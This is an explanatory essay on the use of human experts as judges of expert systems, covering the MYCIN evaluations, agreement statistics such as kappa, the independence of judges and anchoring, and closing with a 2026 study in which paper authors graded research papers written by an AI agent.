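# Evaluating expert systems when no human judge is reliable

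## Why were human experts made the judges of expert systems?

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a field where people rely on specialists, such as medicine, taxation or machine repair. The early ones, from the late 1960s to the 1990s, ran mostly on rules that their builders had obtained from working specialists. Language models, which learn from large bodies of text, now give advice in many of the same fields. Users need to know how good a program's advice is, and the usual way to find out has been to have specialists grade it. A person who grades the answers is called a judge, and the answers that a test treats as correct are called its reference standard, or gold standard.

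Human experts became the judges of expert systems partly because of how people defined these programs. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a study for NASA, describes expert systems as programs that do specialised work normally thought to require human expertise. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, quote a stronger definition by Weiss and Kulikowski, under which an expert system is a model of expert reasoning that reaches the conclusions an expert would reach on a comparable problem. Under that definition, working correctly means agreeing with an expert.

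### A rule, and why its advice is hard to mark

O'Keefe and O'Leary give a rule for diagnosing faults in cars: if the car won't start and the starter motor turns slowly, then check the battery. When a user reports both facts, the inference engine (the part of the program that does the reasoning) finds the matching rule, and the program advises the user to check the battery. A working system may have hundreds of such rules, and the conclusion of one can satisfy a condition of another.

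A driver can test advice to charge the battery by charging it and turning the key. Few applications give advice that is so easy to check. A tax adviser's program may produce a page of text, and O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that comparing it with a plan written by a person takes considerable expertise, and that even an expert may struggle to say how much the two plans differ. This difficulty is common because developers tend to build expert systems for fields where decisions require judgement, since an ordinary program is enough when a formula gives the answer.

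Ordinary programs also come with a specification, a document that states what the program must do. Software engineers test against it in two ways. In Rushby's account, verification checks that each level of the design, down to the code, implements the requirements of the level above. Validation directly demonstrates that the finished program meets its users' original requirements. O'Keefe and O'Leary repeat a shorter definition, in which verification means building the system right and validation means building the right system. For the car program, verification would uncover a second rule with the same two conditions and a contradictory conclusion, regardless of which rule was sound. Validation would have to establish that a slow starter motor is a good reason to check the battery.

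Most expert systems had no specification worth the name. Their builders started from a prototype and went on adding rules until the results looked right. Rushby saw the consequence for testing: a failure can pass unnoticed, because the people using the system do not know what the correct behaviour would have been. Almost any output may look reasonable until a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic strips down the engine. His remedy was to split the requirements. Service requirements cover matters such as input formats, speed and the facilities for explaining an answer, and engineers can state them as exactly as for any other program. Competency requirements cover the quality of the advice, and these, he accepted, may have to stay vague. His own specimen asks for fault diagnosis "at the level of competence of factory experts". (He also wanted a minimum competency, a floor below which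 the system must never fall, and this engineers can sometimes state precisely.)

In that example, the factory expert takes the place of a specification. For problems such as medical diagnosis, where nobody has a complete model of the subject, Rushby thought there was almost certainly no alternative to testing the program against people.

### What turns out to be true, or what an expert would say

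The fullest argument for using human experts as judges came from work on MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotic treatment for serious infections. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a 1984 account of the MYCIN tests, draws largely on the writing of Edward Shortliffe, who designed the program's first formal evaluation. It distinguishes two possible gold standards for an expert system: what eventually turns out to be the correct answer, and what a human expert says is correct when given the same information as the program.

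Medical researchers often judge a new test against an objective standard. To assess a new blood test for liver disease, for example, they compare its results with biopsies from the same patients. If the blood test predicts the biopsy results well, later patients may not need a biopsy. The MYCIN team considered judging its system by the bacteria that the laboratory finally isolated or by the patient's recovery, but rejected both standards.

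The argument rests partly on a hypothetical case in which MYCIN recommends drugs to cover four bacteria that might be causing an infection, and the laboratory then isolates a rare fifth one that nobody expected, including the experts on the case. It is hard to say in what sense the program was wrong. The patient's recovery is no better a guide to whether the advice was right, because some patients die of overwhelming infection despite the best available treatment, and occasionally a patient improves despite the wrong antibiotic.

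These reasons are not equally strong. The rare organism raises a question of fairness, because an adviser is answerable only for what the evidence supported at the time, and judging the advice by later knowledge penalizes good reasoning. Deaths under correct treatment and recoveries under wrong treatment are noise, which shrinks when averaged over many patients, so a trial that compared death rates in large groups could still detect better advice. The MYCIN studies used ten or fifteen cases each, far too few for this. Old records could not show the effect of MYCIN's advice when the physician had prescribed something else, since the result of a treatment the patient never received is a guess.

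So the team took the experts' opinion as the standard and accepted that MYCIN would count as correct when it agreed with them, even if both turned out to be wrong. This is a defensible way to measure whether a decision was sensible on the evidence. But if the program is right and the experts are wrong, the test records an error by the program, so a system that has become better than its judges will lose marks in the cases where it is better.

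Miller (2002), however, argued in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* that evaluators in medical computing should use expert opinion only when no reliable, objective, external standard is available. He thought such a standard was often available for diagnosis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes case records in which a biopsy, autopsy or laboratory test has established the diagnosis, and evaluators have tested diagnostic programs on them. For patients whose diagnosis is still open, he proposed following them under a set protocol until predefined criteria establish one, and excluding the cases that never resolve.

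Miller's proposal weakens the MYCIN team's position less than it may seem to, because the case for expert judges is strongest for advice about treatment, which is what MYCIN gave. Someone may eventually discover whether a diagnosis was right, but a treatment recommendation can be checked only against the results of the treatments that physicians actually gave. Miller himself accepted a role for experts in judging therapy where randomised trials are not feasible. He also conceded that old published cases cannot show how a program performs at the bedside, when the answer is still unknown.

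An expert panel can still set the wrong standard, as one of Miller's examples shows. A program generates an imaginary patient from its stored description of lupus, with fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. The panel chooses Lyme disease as the best diagnosis from these findings. Neither answer should be the standard, because the findings are too nonspecific to support any diagnosis. A true expert would say that the evidence is insufficient, but Miller observed that experts rarely say this when consulted as experts.

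### Three jobs for an expert in a test

Testing a program "against experts" can mean quite different designs. *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects* (Hripcsak and Wilcox, 2002) separated three roles.

Experts may do the same task as the system, and the evaluator then combines their answers into a reference standard and scores the system against it. They may instead judge directly whether the system's output is appropriate, which suits tasks with too many acceptable answers to list in full. They may also serve as comparison subjects, doing the task and being graded in the same way as the system so that the evaluator can compare the scores. A system's score of 65 per cent, which might look poor on its own, is slightly better than that of practising specialists if they score 62.

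When experts set the standard or judge the output, the evaluator has no independent answer and takes expert opinion as the next best thing. Using experts as comparison subjects doesn't solve this problem, as Miller noted, because the evaluator still needs something to grade them by. In MYCIN's last evaluation, one group of physicians (with a student among them) served as comparison subjects and a separate panel did the judging, so the test both compared MYCIN with expert opinion and used expert opinion to grade it. The team could learn how the panel ranked MYCIN among prescribers, but not whether the panel was right.

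How evaluators choose the experts matters in every role the experts play, and the usual criteria are weak. If a profession already has a rigorous procedure for assessing its members, Rushby suggested using it both to pick the experts and to assess the program. He found that people more commonly judge expertise by testimonials, years of training, seniority and salary. None of these measures how often the person is right. Whichever standard the parties chose, he wanted them to agree on it before anyone began to build the system, and to keep to it.

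### Agreement, reliability and validity

If the standard consists of expert opinion, an obvious check is whether the experts agree. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, but it can make judges look much more reliable than they are. O'Keefe and O'Leary discuss programs that predict bankruptcy, and note that between 95 and 98 per cent of American firms survive any given year. Suppose two judges who know nothing about business each label 96 per cent of firms as safe, choosing at random. They will agree on about 92 per cent of the firms (0.96 × 0.96, plus 0.04 × 0.04 for the firms both label as unsafe).

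Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that goes beyond chance and divides it by the most that could have gone beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two ignorant judges get a kappa of zero. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. The correction also matters for real experts. In MYCIN's last evaluation, pairs of judges agreed on 59 per cent of verdicts, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, and the average approval rate was 58.5 per cent. If every judge approved at that rate, they would agree by chance on about 51 per cent of verdicts, so kappa would be roughly 0.16.

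Figures like these describe reliability, which is how consistently the same judge, or another judge from the same pool, gives the same verdict on the same answer. Evaluators can measure reliability without knowing any correct answers. In *A Reliability Study for Evaluating Information Extraction from Radiology Reports*, Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999) had 24 physicians from two sites and two specialities read chest X-ray reports and judge which conditions were present. They then computed how reliable a reference standard made from such judgements would be.

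A verdict is valid if it is correct, whether or not other judges agree with it. Judges who contradict each other cannot all be correct, so low reliability means that some verdicts are invalid. High reliability proves little about validity, because physicians who learned the same mistake from the same teacher will agree with each other. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses’ thresholds* makes this point about telephone triage, in which emergency nurses assign callers a priority code. High agreement among the nurses is necessary but not sufficient, since they could agree on codes that do not fit the urgency of the patient's condition. The paper proposes comparing the nurses with "reference experts", such as the heads of the nursing staff, whose judgements the method assumes to be fully consistent with the triage protocol. This assumption leaves open whether the reference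 experts' own judgements are valid.

### The objections to expert judges

Doubts about this way of testing were in print by the late 1980s. Rushby reproduces a summary of them by Green and Keyes, who had written one of the few papers on quality assurance for expert systems. They wrote that an expert may not be available, or may not be independent when the evaluation needs to be. Experts also "may be prejudiced or parochial", and the problem may be one that no human can solve reliably or efficiently.

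A judge is independent if his or her errors are neither caused by nor shared with the system, its builders or the other judges. The clearest breach is the old and convenient practice of having the specialist who supplied the program's knowledge certify that it performs at his or her own level. Such a judge will approve every mistake that he or she passed on to the program. O'Keefe and O'Leary mention the practice only to dismiss it.

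Judges can be biased by prejudice or parochialism. A prejudiced judge grades an answer by its source, for example by marking it down because a computer produced it. To counter this, Rushby recommended blinding, which means hiding from the judge who or what produced each answer. A parochial judge grades by the habits of one hospital, region or school of thought. Blinding doesn't correct this, because the judge applies the same habits to every answer. Judges from elsewhere may help, though they have their own habits.

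Tasks that people can't do reliably are the hardest of these difficulties to fix, because even honest, independent and blinded judges may not know the answer. Psychologists had been collecting evidence of this since the 1950s. Rushby reports a study in which expert judges predicted the grade averages of students at the University of Oregon. Their predictions had an average validity of 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A formula that gave every piece of information equal weight reached 0.60. Grading that formula by its agreement with the experts would have penalized it for being more accurate than they were.

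Rushby wrote that when a system aims to reproduce human skill, there is no alternative to evaluating it against human experts, and most of his advice is about how to do so carefully. He also reported that Green and Keyes saw a vicious circle in which nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because nobody had done it.

Language models have revived the question because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and evaluators often test them against people's opinions too. Human judgement can therefore shape both the model and its test. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, for example, three experts rated examination questions independently, without conferring, and their majority verdict became the reference standard for three language models. Where no two experts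 agreed, the lower rating stood. This rule is easy to reproduce, but a model that agreed with the outvoted expert was marked wrong even if that expert was right.

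## What did the three MYCIN evaluations reveal about expert judges?

The MYCIN team at Stanford formally tested its program three times in the 1970s, each time asking infectious disease specialists to judge whether its advice was acceptable. The team redesigned the test after each of the first two rounds, mostly because of problems with the judging. Only the third test measured how specialists scored when other specialists graded them, and the earlier scores were very hard to interpret without that comparison.

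### Five judges from Stanford

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, revising its rules whenever a case exposed a problem. The physicians on the project liked the results, but according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, the whole group worried about relying on anecdotes, a practice critics had attacked in other AI and medical computing work. Shortliffe therefore ran a formal experiment and reported it in his 1974 dissertation.

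Five faculty members and fellows (physicians training in a specialty) from Stanford's own infectious disease division reviewed 15 cases. Each judge ran the first case through MYCIN in person, then read printouts of the other 14, which showed the program's questions and its advice. Shortliffe had inserted his own questions at several points, asking whether MYCIN had correctly decided that the patient needed treatment, whether it had picked out the bacteria that mattered and identified them, and whether it had chosen suitable drugs.

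The judges gave MYCIN an approval rating of just under 75 per cent. The team found this encouraging but suspected that it was too low for a truly expert program. They couldn't be sure, because nobody knew how the same judges would have rated a human specialist.

The judges also complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a typescript, and they wondered how the program could. Some balked at the time it took to work through all 15 cases. The team saw signs that the judges were holding a computer to a different, perhaps stricter, standard than a human consultant. Critics objected that the judges worked where the program had been built. Prescribing habits and the drug resistance of bacteria vary by region, so approval at Stanford might not carry over to a hospital elsewhere.

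### Ten judges, half of them from outside

The next study, also on bacteremia, began in January 1976. Stanley Cohen, the professor of medicine who led the project, gave its early results in *Biomedical Knowledge Engineering and Infectious Diseases* (1977), an application for federal research money. Five of the judges were nationally recognised authorities at other institutions, and five were fellows at Stanford. The team paid them a small fee to encourage careful work, but some still took more than a year to return their forms.

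The cases were 15 consecutive patients with bacteria in a blood sample, after a few stated exclusions. MYCIN recommended treatment for 11. For the other four, it classified the bacteria as contaminants, which had got into the sample without infecting the patient. Each judge wrote down a diagnosis and a treatment before reading MYCIN's. The judges again knew they were grading a program.

Nine of the ten had replied when Cohen wrote. He counted their verdicts in two ways, which gave quite different impressions:

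| What the judges graded | Individual verdicts in MYCIN's favour | Cases in which most judges favoured MYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the bacteria | 75.6% | 9 of 11 |
| Choice of drugs | 75% | 10 of 11 |
| Overall performance "good" or "excellent" | 59.3% | 9 of 15 |

*The Problem of Evaluation* reports that a majority of experts in this study approved in about 75 per cent of cases, no better than in 1974 despite two years of work on the rules. In Cohen's early figures for choice of drugs, however, 75 per cent is the share of individual verdicts, and a majority of judges approved in 91 per cent of cases. Cohen's two figures are compatible, because if nine judges each independently accept a treatment three times out of four, a majority will accept it about 95 per cent of the time.

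The distinction matters because the team wanted a majority of experts to approve in at least 90 per cent of cases before it released MYCIN for clinical use. On Cohen's preliminary count, the program had already met this target for choice of drugs, but there were only 11 cases, and one more rejection would have lowered its approval rate to 82 per cent.

Cohen saw that the highest approval rate MYCIN could attain might be well below 100 per cent. The experts had not agreed among themselves on what treatment each patient should get, so no program could satisfy all of them. He thought the study should instead test whether experts approve of MYCIN's advice as often as they approve of each other's. The 1976 data couldn't show this because the judges had graded MYCIN but not one another, and the team would have needed a second round of questionnaires.

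The closest measure he had was a count of exact matches. Any two experts chose identical drugs 35 per cent of the time, while MYCIN's choice matched an expert's only 12 per cent of the time. The gap is weaker evidence against MYCIN than it looks, because two different prescriptions may be equally good, and at least four of the nine experts came from one department, which may have raised their agreement with each other. The team had not finished developing a measure of how far apart two prescriptions were, based on factors such as toxicity and effectiveness. Still, the figures show that MYCIN was not yet prescribing as a typical member of the group would.

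The judges also couldn't follow one of their instructions. The form asked them to choose drugs for the bacteria MYCIN had named, even if they disagreed with its diagnosis, so that the team could assess its choice of drugs separately. Their answers were inconsistent. Cohen concluded that they couldn't set aside their own diagnoses, and he left the data out.

### Ten prescribers and a blinded panel

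For the last study, the team hid the source of each prescription and had the judges grade human prescribers alongside the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) reported the results in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. The disease this time was meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, which physicians often have to treat before a laboratory can identify the cause.

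A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, bacterial and viral cases, with at most three viral. The team wrote a summary of each patient's condition up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries alone, without altering the program. Five Stanford faculty members, a fellow, a resident (a hospital physician still in training) and a senior medical student wrote prescriptions from the same summaries. None of them had worked on MYCIN. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the hospital had actually given, each case had ten prescriptions.

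The eight judges worked at other institutions and had published on the clinical management of meningitis. They received each case summary with its ten prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and they did not know that a computer had written any of them. For each case, they recorded their own recommendation, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Either of the first two marks counted as acceptance. Eight judges, ten prescribers and ten cases gave 800 verdicts.

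| Prescriber | Verdicts of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases accepted by at least five judges (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
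| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that the judges rated MYCIN higher than any of the nine human prescribers. This is true of individual verdicts, where MYCIN led the best faculty member by two out of 80. But MYCIN tied with the county hospital's physicians on the number of cases in which a majority of judges accepted the prescription, with seven each.

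The panel's grades evidently reflected skill at least partly. It ranked the student last and the resident below four of the five faculty specialists, but it put the resident slightly above the fifth.

The scores changed the team's idea of what an expert program should achieve. No specialist came near 90 per cent on individual verdicts or on cases, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent on verdicts and 44 per cent on cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* says the 90 per cent target may have been unrealistic because it allowed too little for disagreement among experts. It puts the best faculty ratings at 70 to 80 per cent, but the highest in the published table is 62.5 per cent, and both figures are well below the target.

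How far specialists fall short depends on how difficult the cases are. Yu and colleagues asked for difficult ones, and in six of the ten the smear of spinal fluid showed no organisms, so prescribers and judges had to rely on the clinical picture. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that routine cases would probably have produced more consensus. A specialist might reach 90 per cent on easy patients, and MYCIN itself apparently did so in 1976 on the majority count.

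### Approved prescriptions and effective ones

The last column of the table does not depend on the judges. Laboratories had eventually identified the cause of each infection, so the team could check whether each prescription would have worked against it. The team did not want this to be the only criterion, because a good prescriber must also cover other likely organisms and avoid unnecessary drugs.

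The prescribers rank differently by panel approval than by the number of treatable pathogens they missed. Faculty member 5 had the second-lowest approval but missed none. Faculty members 1 and 2 and the fellow, who ranked just behind MYCIN in approval, each missed one.

MYCIN's drugs covered the pathogen in all ten cases, but in three it failed to win approval from a majority of the eight judges. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, it prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges had recommended the same, while the other four wanted chloramphenicol as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. The tie counted as a failure because a majority required five votes. MYCIN also prescribed penicillin alone for a streptococcal and a listeria infection, where most judges preferred two drugs. The judges' caution may have been sound, since nobody knew the organism at the time of treatment.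 Their objections show that they wanted a wider margin of safety, not that MYCIN's treatment would have failed.

Judging prescribers only by missed pathogens would reward overprescribing, since one who gave every patient every antibiotic would have a perfect record. The county hospital's physicians never missed a pathogen, partly because they prescribed broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs have toxic effects and can lead to further infections, and the panel could take these harms into account.

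The count of missed pathogens also depends largely on one patient. Five of the study's seven misses occurred in a case of tuberculous meningitis. Since only five prescribers missed anything, all five must have missed the tuberculosis, and the student must have made the other two misses. Without that patient, only the student would have missed a pathogen.

The judges had trouble with tuberculosis too. In one case MYCIN chose antituberculous drugs and most of the panel agreed, but two judges marked the treatment unacceptable. The article does not state whether this was the patient with proven tuberculosis. If it was, two of the nation's published authorities rejected the treatment the patient needed, and the study counted their verdicts as two errors by MYCIN.

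### How far the judges agreed

The journal's editors had required the team to shorten its data analysis. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the 800 verdicts to see how good they were. *The Problem of Evaluation* draws on his internal memo.

He first looked for contradictions. In 15 verdicts, judges did not accept a prescription identical to their own recommendation. He found another 22 inconsistencies where a judge gave different verdicts on the same treatment for the same patient, proposed by two prescribers. These 37 demonstrably inconsistent verdicts made up 4.6 per cent of the total.

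Some of the contradictions may have come from the forms, which showed doses as well as drugs. The team had asked for a verdict on the drugs alone, but some judges seem to have rejected a prescription because of its dose. Even so, 4.6 per cent probably underestimates how often the judges were inconsistent. Letsinger could detect a contradiction only where a treatment appeared twice or matched the judge's own, and many of the 800 verdicts could not be checked in either way.

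Disagreement between judges was much more common. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, Letsinger found no two-thirds majority (at least six of the eight judges) for either acceptance or rejection. If the judges had instead tossed coins weighted to match the panel's overall acceptance rate, about 70 prescriptions would have had no such majority (calculated from the table, not reported in the memo).

The 59 per cent agreement between pairs of judges also comes from his memo (the exact figure is 59.1). The table makes it possible to correct this for chance. It contains 428 acceptances out of 800 verdicts, a rate of 0.535. If every judge accepted at that rate, the calculation is:

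chance agreement = 0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50

kappa = (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

This kappa was also calculated from the published figures, since the team did not report one. If some judges were more lenient than others, chance agreement would be slightly lower and kappa slightly higher. The lower kappa of 0.16 uses the prescribers' mean score from Letsinger's memo, 0.585, but the table gives 0.535. Correcting the 37 inconsistent verdicts cannot explain the gap, because even if every correction had turned a rejection into an acceptance, the mean would have risen only to 0.581. Whichever mean is used, the judges achieved less than a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

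Such weak agreement makes it hard to tell good prescribers from bad ones. If judges agree no more often than they disagree, each prescription tends to get about four acceptances out of eight, and every prescriber scores near 40 out of 80. Seven of the ten prescribers in the table scored between 44 and 52.

### Looking for a cause of the disagreement

Letsinger hoped to find a pattern he could correct for, such as a few odd cases or eccentric prescribers that caused most of the disagreement and could be set aside. But agreement varied little from one prescriber to another, with a standard deviation of under 6 percentage points, and only somewhat more from case to case, at just under 10.

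Adjusting the scores for leniency, another possible cause of the disagreement, would not have helped. Two judges with the same medical views will often disagree if one more readily accepts departures from his or her own choice. If this had explained the disagreement, the pairs with the most similar acceptance rates should also have agreed most. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0353, practically zero.

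Letsinger then looked for schools of thought, groups of judges who agreed among themselves and disagreed with outsiders. He found traces of two. Judges 1, 3 and 4 agreed with one another more than average, as did judges 2 and 6, and agreement between the groups was below average. But judge 8 agreed more than average with all five. Letsinger thought the groups were probably real but too weak to account for much.

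He pointed out a weakness in his method of counting. When four prescribers recommend the same treatment and two judges differ over it, the tally counts four disagreements over one question. After he merged equivalent treatments, the ten prescriptions for each case included an average of 4.2 distinct ones. The 100 prescriptions therefore represented about 42 separate questions, and many of the 800 verdicts were repeats.

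Merging the treatments let him grade the judges as well. When a judge's own recommendation matched one of the prescriptions, the other seven judges had in effect already graded it. This was true of 71 of the judges' 80 recommendations. The judges were national specialists, but their mean score was 0.699, which means their colleagues on the panel ruled against them about three times in ten. Half the judges scored higher than the best prescriber. Cohen had wanted this comparison in 1977, and it is the strongest evidence that 90 per cent had been too much to ask.

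Even this score may overstate the judges' performance. They were supposed to write down their own treatment before turning the page to see the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped them from looking first. The list may have reminded some of them of a drug or a diagnosis that they would otherwise have overlooked. The Stanford faculty had no such list, and three of them met the criteria for a place on the national panel. The team suspected that the list partly explained why the judges outscored the faculty. Letsinger also took the higher score to suggest that much of the panel's disagreement concerned treatments that no judge had recommended. The judges agreed more about what they would prescribe themselves than about which of other people's prescriptions were acceptable.

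### What the design can support

Yu and colleagues tested whether the differences between prescribers could be due to chance. Their analysis of variance treated each judge's total for each prescriber, from 0 to 10, as a single observation. Ten prescribers and eight judges gave 80 totals, so the test had 9 and 70 degrees of freedom (10 − 1 and 80 − 10). F was 3.29 (p < 0.01), so the prescribers did not all perform equally by the judges' ratings.

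The team also used Tukey's range test, which compares prescribers two at a time. Calculating from the published F value, two prescribers had to differ by about 28 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level (the study does not report this threshold). MYCIN scored 35 points above the student but only 22.5 above the lowest faculty member. On these figures, MYCIN differed significantly from the student but not from any of the physicians. This fits the team's claim that MYCIN compared favourably with specialists, but it does not show that the program was better than any of them. Nor does it show that they were equal, because a real difference in either direction could have gone undetected when even a 20-point gap was not significant.

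The totals also limit what the test can establish about other patients. Each total adds up a judge's verdicts over all ten cases, so the calculation leaves out how much a prescriber's performance varied from case to case. At best, the result indicates how a similar panel would have rated the same prescriptions for the same ten patients. Each case supplied eight of a prescriber's 80 verdicts, so replacing a single patient could have moved a score by as much as 10 points, four times MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member. The team called the small number of cases its main limitation and attributed this to the time judges needed to rate 100 prescriptions. It said several hundred further cases had confirmed MYCIN's competence, but gave no comparable scores for them.

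The three studies also don't measure how much the judges in the unblinded tests were prejudiced against a computer. MYCIN's approval fell from about 75 per cent in 1976, when the judges knew what they were grading, to 65 per cent on the meningitis cases, when they did not. The fall can't be attributed to blinding, because the team had also changed the disease, replaced consecutive patients with deliberately difficult ones, recruited new judges and given them different material to read. To isolate prejudice, the team would have had to show the same prescriptions to two similar panels and tell only one of them which were MYCIN's.

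## When does an expert judge lack independence?

A judge's errors can be tied to the people who built the system, to the answer the system gave, or to the errors of the other judges. Removing one of these ties often leaves the others in place. For instance, the MYCIN team recruited judges from other institutions to avoid using judges from the program's home department, but the recruits could still look at the program's prescriptions before writing their own.

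### Builders, sponsors and outsiders

Few early expert systems were formally tested. *Validation of Expert System Performance* (Balci and Smith, 1986) called most validation ad hoc and informal, and some of it of dubious value. *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) treated objectivity largely as a question of who does the testing, and considered several possible testers.

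The programmer tests the system constantly while building it and knows it better than anyone. But the programmer also wants it to succeed, and may cut testing when time or money runs short. O'Keefe and O'Leary compare leaving all validation to the programmer with letting a fox guard a henhouse. They also cite a survey of developers which found that validation generally received much less of the budget than planned.

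The sponsor or end user can run an acceptance test, as buyers of ordinary software do. This works if the parties have agreed on clear criteria and the system has stopped changing. But many sponsors don't know enough about the field to judge the system's advice. O'Keefe and O'Leary expect the developers then to validate the system themselves and win the sponsor's confidence by reporting how they did it, which leaves the sponsor's approval dependent on the developers' own account.

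Third-party experts had no part in the development and, ideally, don't work for the sponsor. O'Keefe and O'Leary find them the most attractive choice for objectivity but warn that outsiders can also be biased. Outsiders are also expensive. Developers often build an expert system because specialists in the field are scarce, and a formal test takes up more of those specialists' time.

### What the source expert can certify

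The cheapest specialist to consult is the one who supplied the system's knowledge. Signed approval from this source expert is convenient for legal liability, as O'Keefe and O'Leary note, but it is weak evidence that the system's advice is correct.

A program's agreement with its source expert shows at most that it answers as the expert would. Suppose the expert is right in 85 cases out of 100, and the program gives the same answer as the expert in 95. The program could be right in anywhere from 80 to 90 cases, depending on whether its five different answers replaced right answers or corrected wrong ones. A program that corrected all 15 of the expert's errors and matched the expert elsewhere would be right every time, but it would agree with the expert in only 85 cases, so a test of agreement would rank it below the first program.

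A source expert can still catch some errors. Knowledge can get lost when the expert explains it to the programmer, and again when the programmer turns the interview into rules. The source expert is well placed to find both kinds of loss, and may also recognise a slip. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a system for selecting personnel that disagreed with an earlier expert decision in several test cases because the expert had missed or misread something. The system gained credibility once people saw the expert's mistakes. But experts recognise slips by checking them against what they believe, so this check fails when the belief itself is wrong.

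Fidelity to a particular person is the right thing to test when the purpose is to model that person. AUDIT-PLANNER, a program from the 1980s, judged materiality, which is how large an error in a company's accounts must be before it matters to their readers. McCarthy, Denna and Gal (1990), in *Expert Systems and AI-Based Decision Support in Auditing*, valued it as a model of one person's expertise. For research into how auditors think, a program that reproduced that person's mistakes would be a better model, but a company that wanted sound materiality judgements would need a different test.

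### Seeing the system's answer first

Even a judge with no connection to the builders may lose independence by reading the system's answer before giving their own. People's estimates tend to move towards a figure they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. In a test of an expert system, anchoring makes the judge's answer depend partly on the system's.

Two tests of EDP-XPERT recorded experts' answers before and after they saw the system's. The program helped computer audit specialists assess the controls in a company's computerised accounts. O'Leary and Watkins, in *Review of Expert Systems in Auditing*, give one of its rules: if the message control software is complete, the recovery measures are adequate and the documentation leaves a full audit trail, then there is strong evidence of adequate controls over data loss. The system reported confidence levels for supervision, database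 management and applications.

In the tests O'Keefe and O'Leary describe, the auditors and the system each produced their measures, and the developers compared them. The auditors then saw the system's output and could give a second measure. In the first test, with fairly junior specialists, a "significant number" changed their answers. O'Keefe and O'Leary give no count and don't say whether the senior specialists in the second test revised theirs.

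The auditors may have made the revisions because the system pointed out something they had overlooked, in which case they were right to revise, or simply because they had seen a figure. Auditing rarely shows which happened, because many audit problems never give feedback on whether an answer was correct, as O'Leary and Watkins note. An experimenter could find out by showing some auditors a deliberately wrong figure and others the system's real output. If the first group moved towards the wrong figure as readily as the second moved towards the real one, anchoring would be the better explanation.

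Either way, the second measure is no use for scoring the system. Suppose an auditor would rate a company's controls at 60 out of 100, sees the system's rating of 80, and settles on 75. The recorded disagreement drops from 20 points to 5, although the system has not improved. O'Keefe and O'Leary suggested using the revisions instead to test systems meant to support a human decision. In that case the evaluator wants to know how the system's advice changes the auditor's final answer, because that answer is the end product.

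The second test also shows a dependence in the other direction, of the program on the expert. In *A Case Study and Field Evaluation of EDP‐XPERT*, Messier and Hansen (1992) had senior specialists use the program on two case studies and then on audits they had recently completed. It did well on the case studies but worse on the real audits. Its conclusions also shifted when the researchers moderately altered the judgements the specialists had entered. An auditor who misreads the evidence will therefore pass the error on to the program, and the two may agree because they share it.

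An evaluator can prevent anchoring by having the judge write down an answer before seeing the system's. This takes much more expert time, because the judge must solve every case as well as grade it. For the MYCIN meningitis study, eight specialists had to produce 80 recommendations of their own in addition to 800 verdicts. An evaluator who doesn't have enough expert time to do this for every case can do it for a random sample. If judges agree with the system much more often on the cases where they saw its answer first, the difference is an estimate of how much that answer swayed them.

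A judge who answers first may then treat that answer as the standard, as half the MYCIN panel apparently did over meningococcal meningitis.

### Judges who had spent months on the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes close to the most extreme case of experts answering a question themselves before judging an AI system's answer. The team obtained the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect that a model's input data have drifted from its training data. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if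 reviewing for the conference.

These judges were unusually competent because they had worked on the same questions for months. The findings were not yet public, so the agents could not have copied them. The judges had also formed their own views before reading the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

Several pressures in the study favoured low marks. The judges knew that an AI agent had written the papers, which Kirgis and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the risk that authors would prefer the method they had chosen. The judges also had a stake in the result, since an agent that matched months of their work in six days would have made that work look less impressive. They were co-authors of the evaluation, and one member of the core team that ran it had co-authored one of the two original papers. Kirgis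 and colleagues add that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace.

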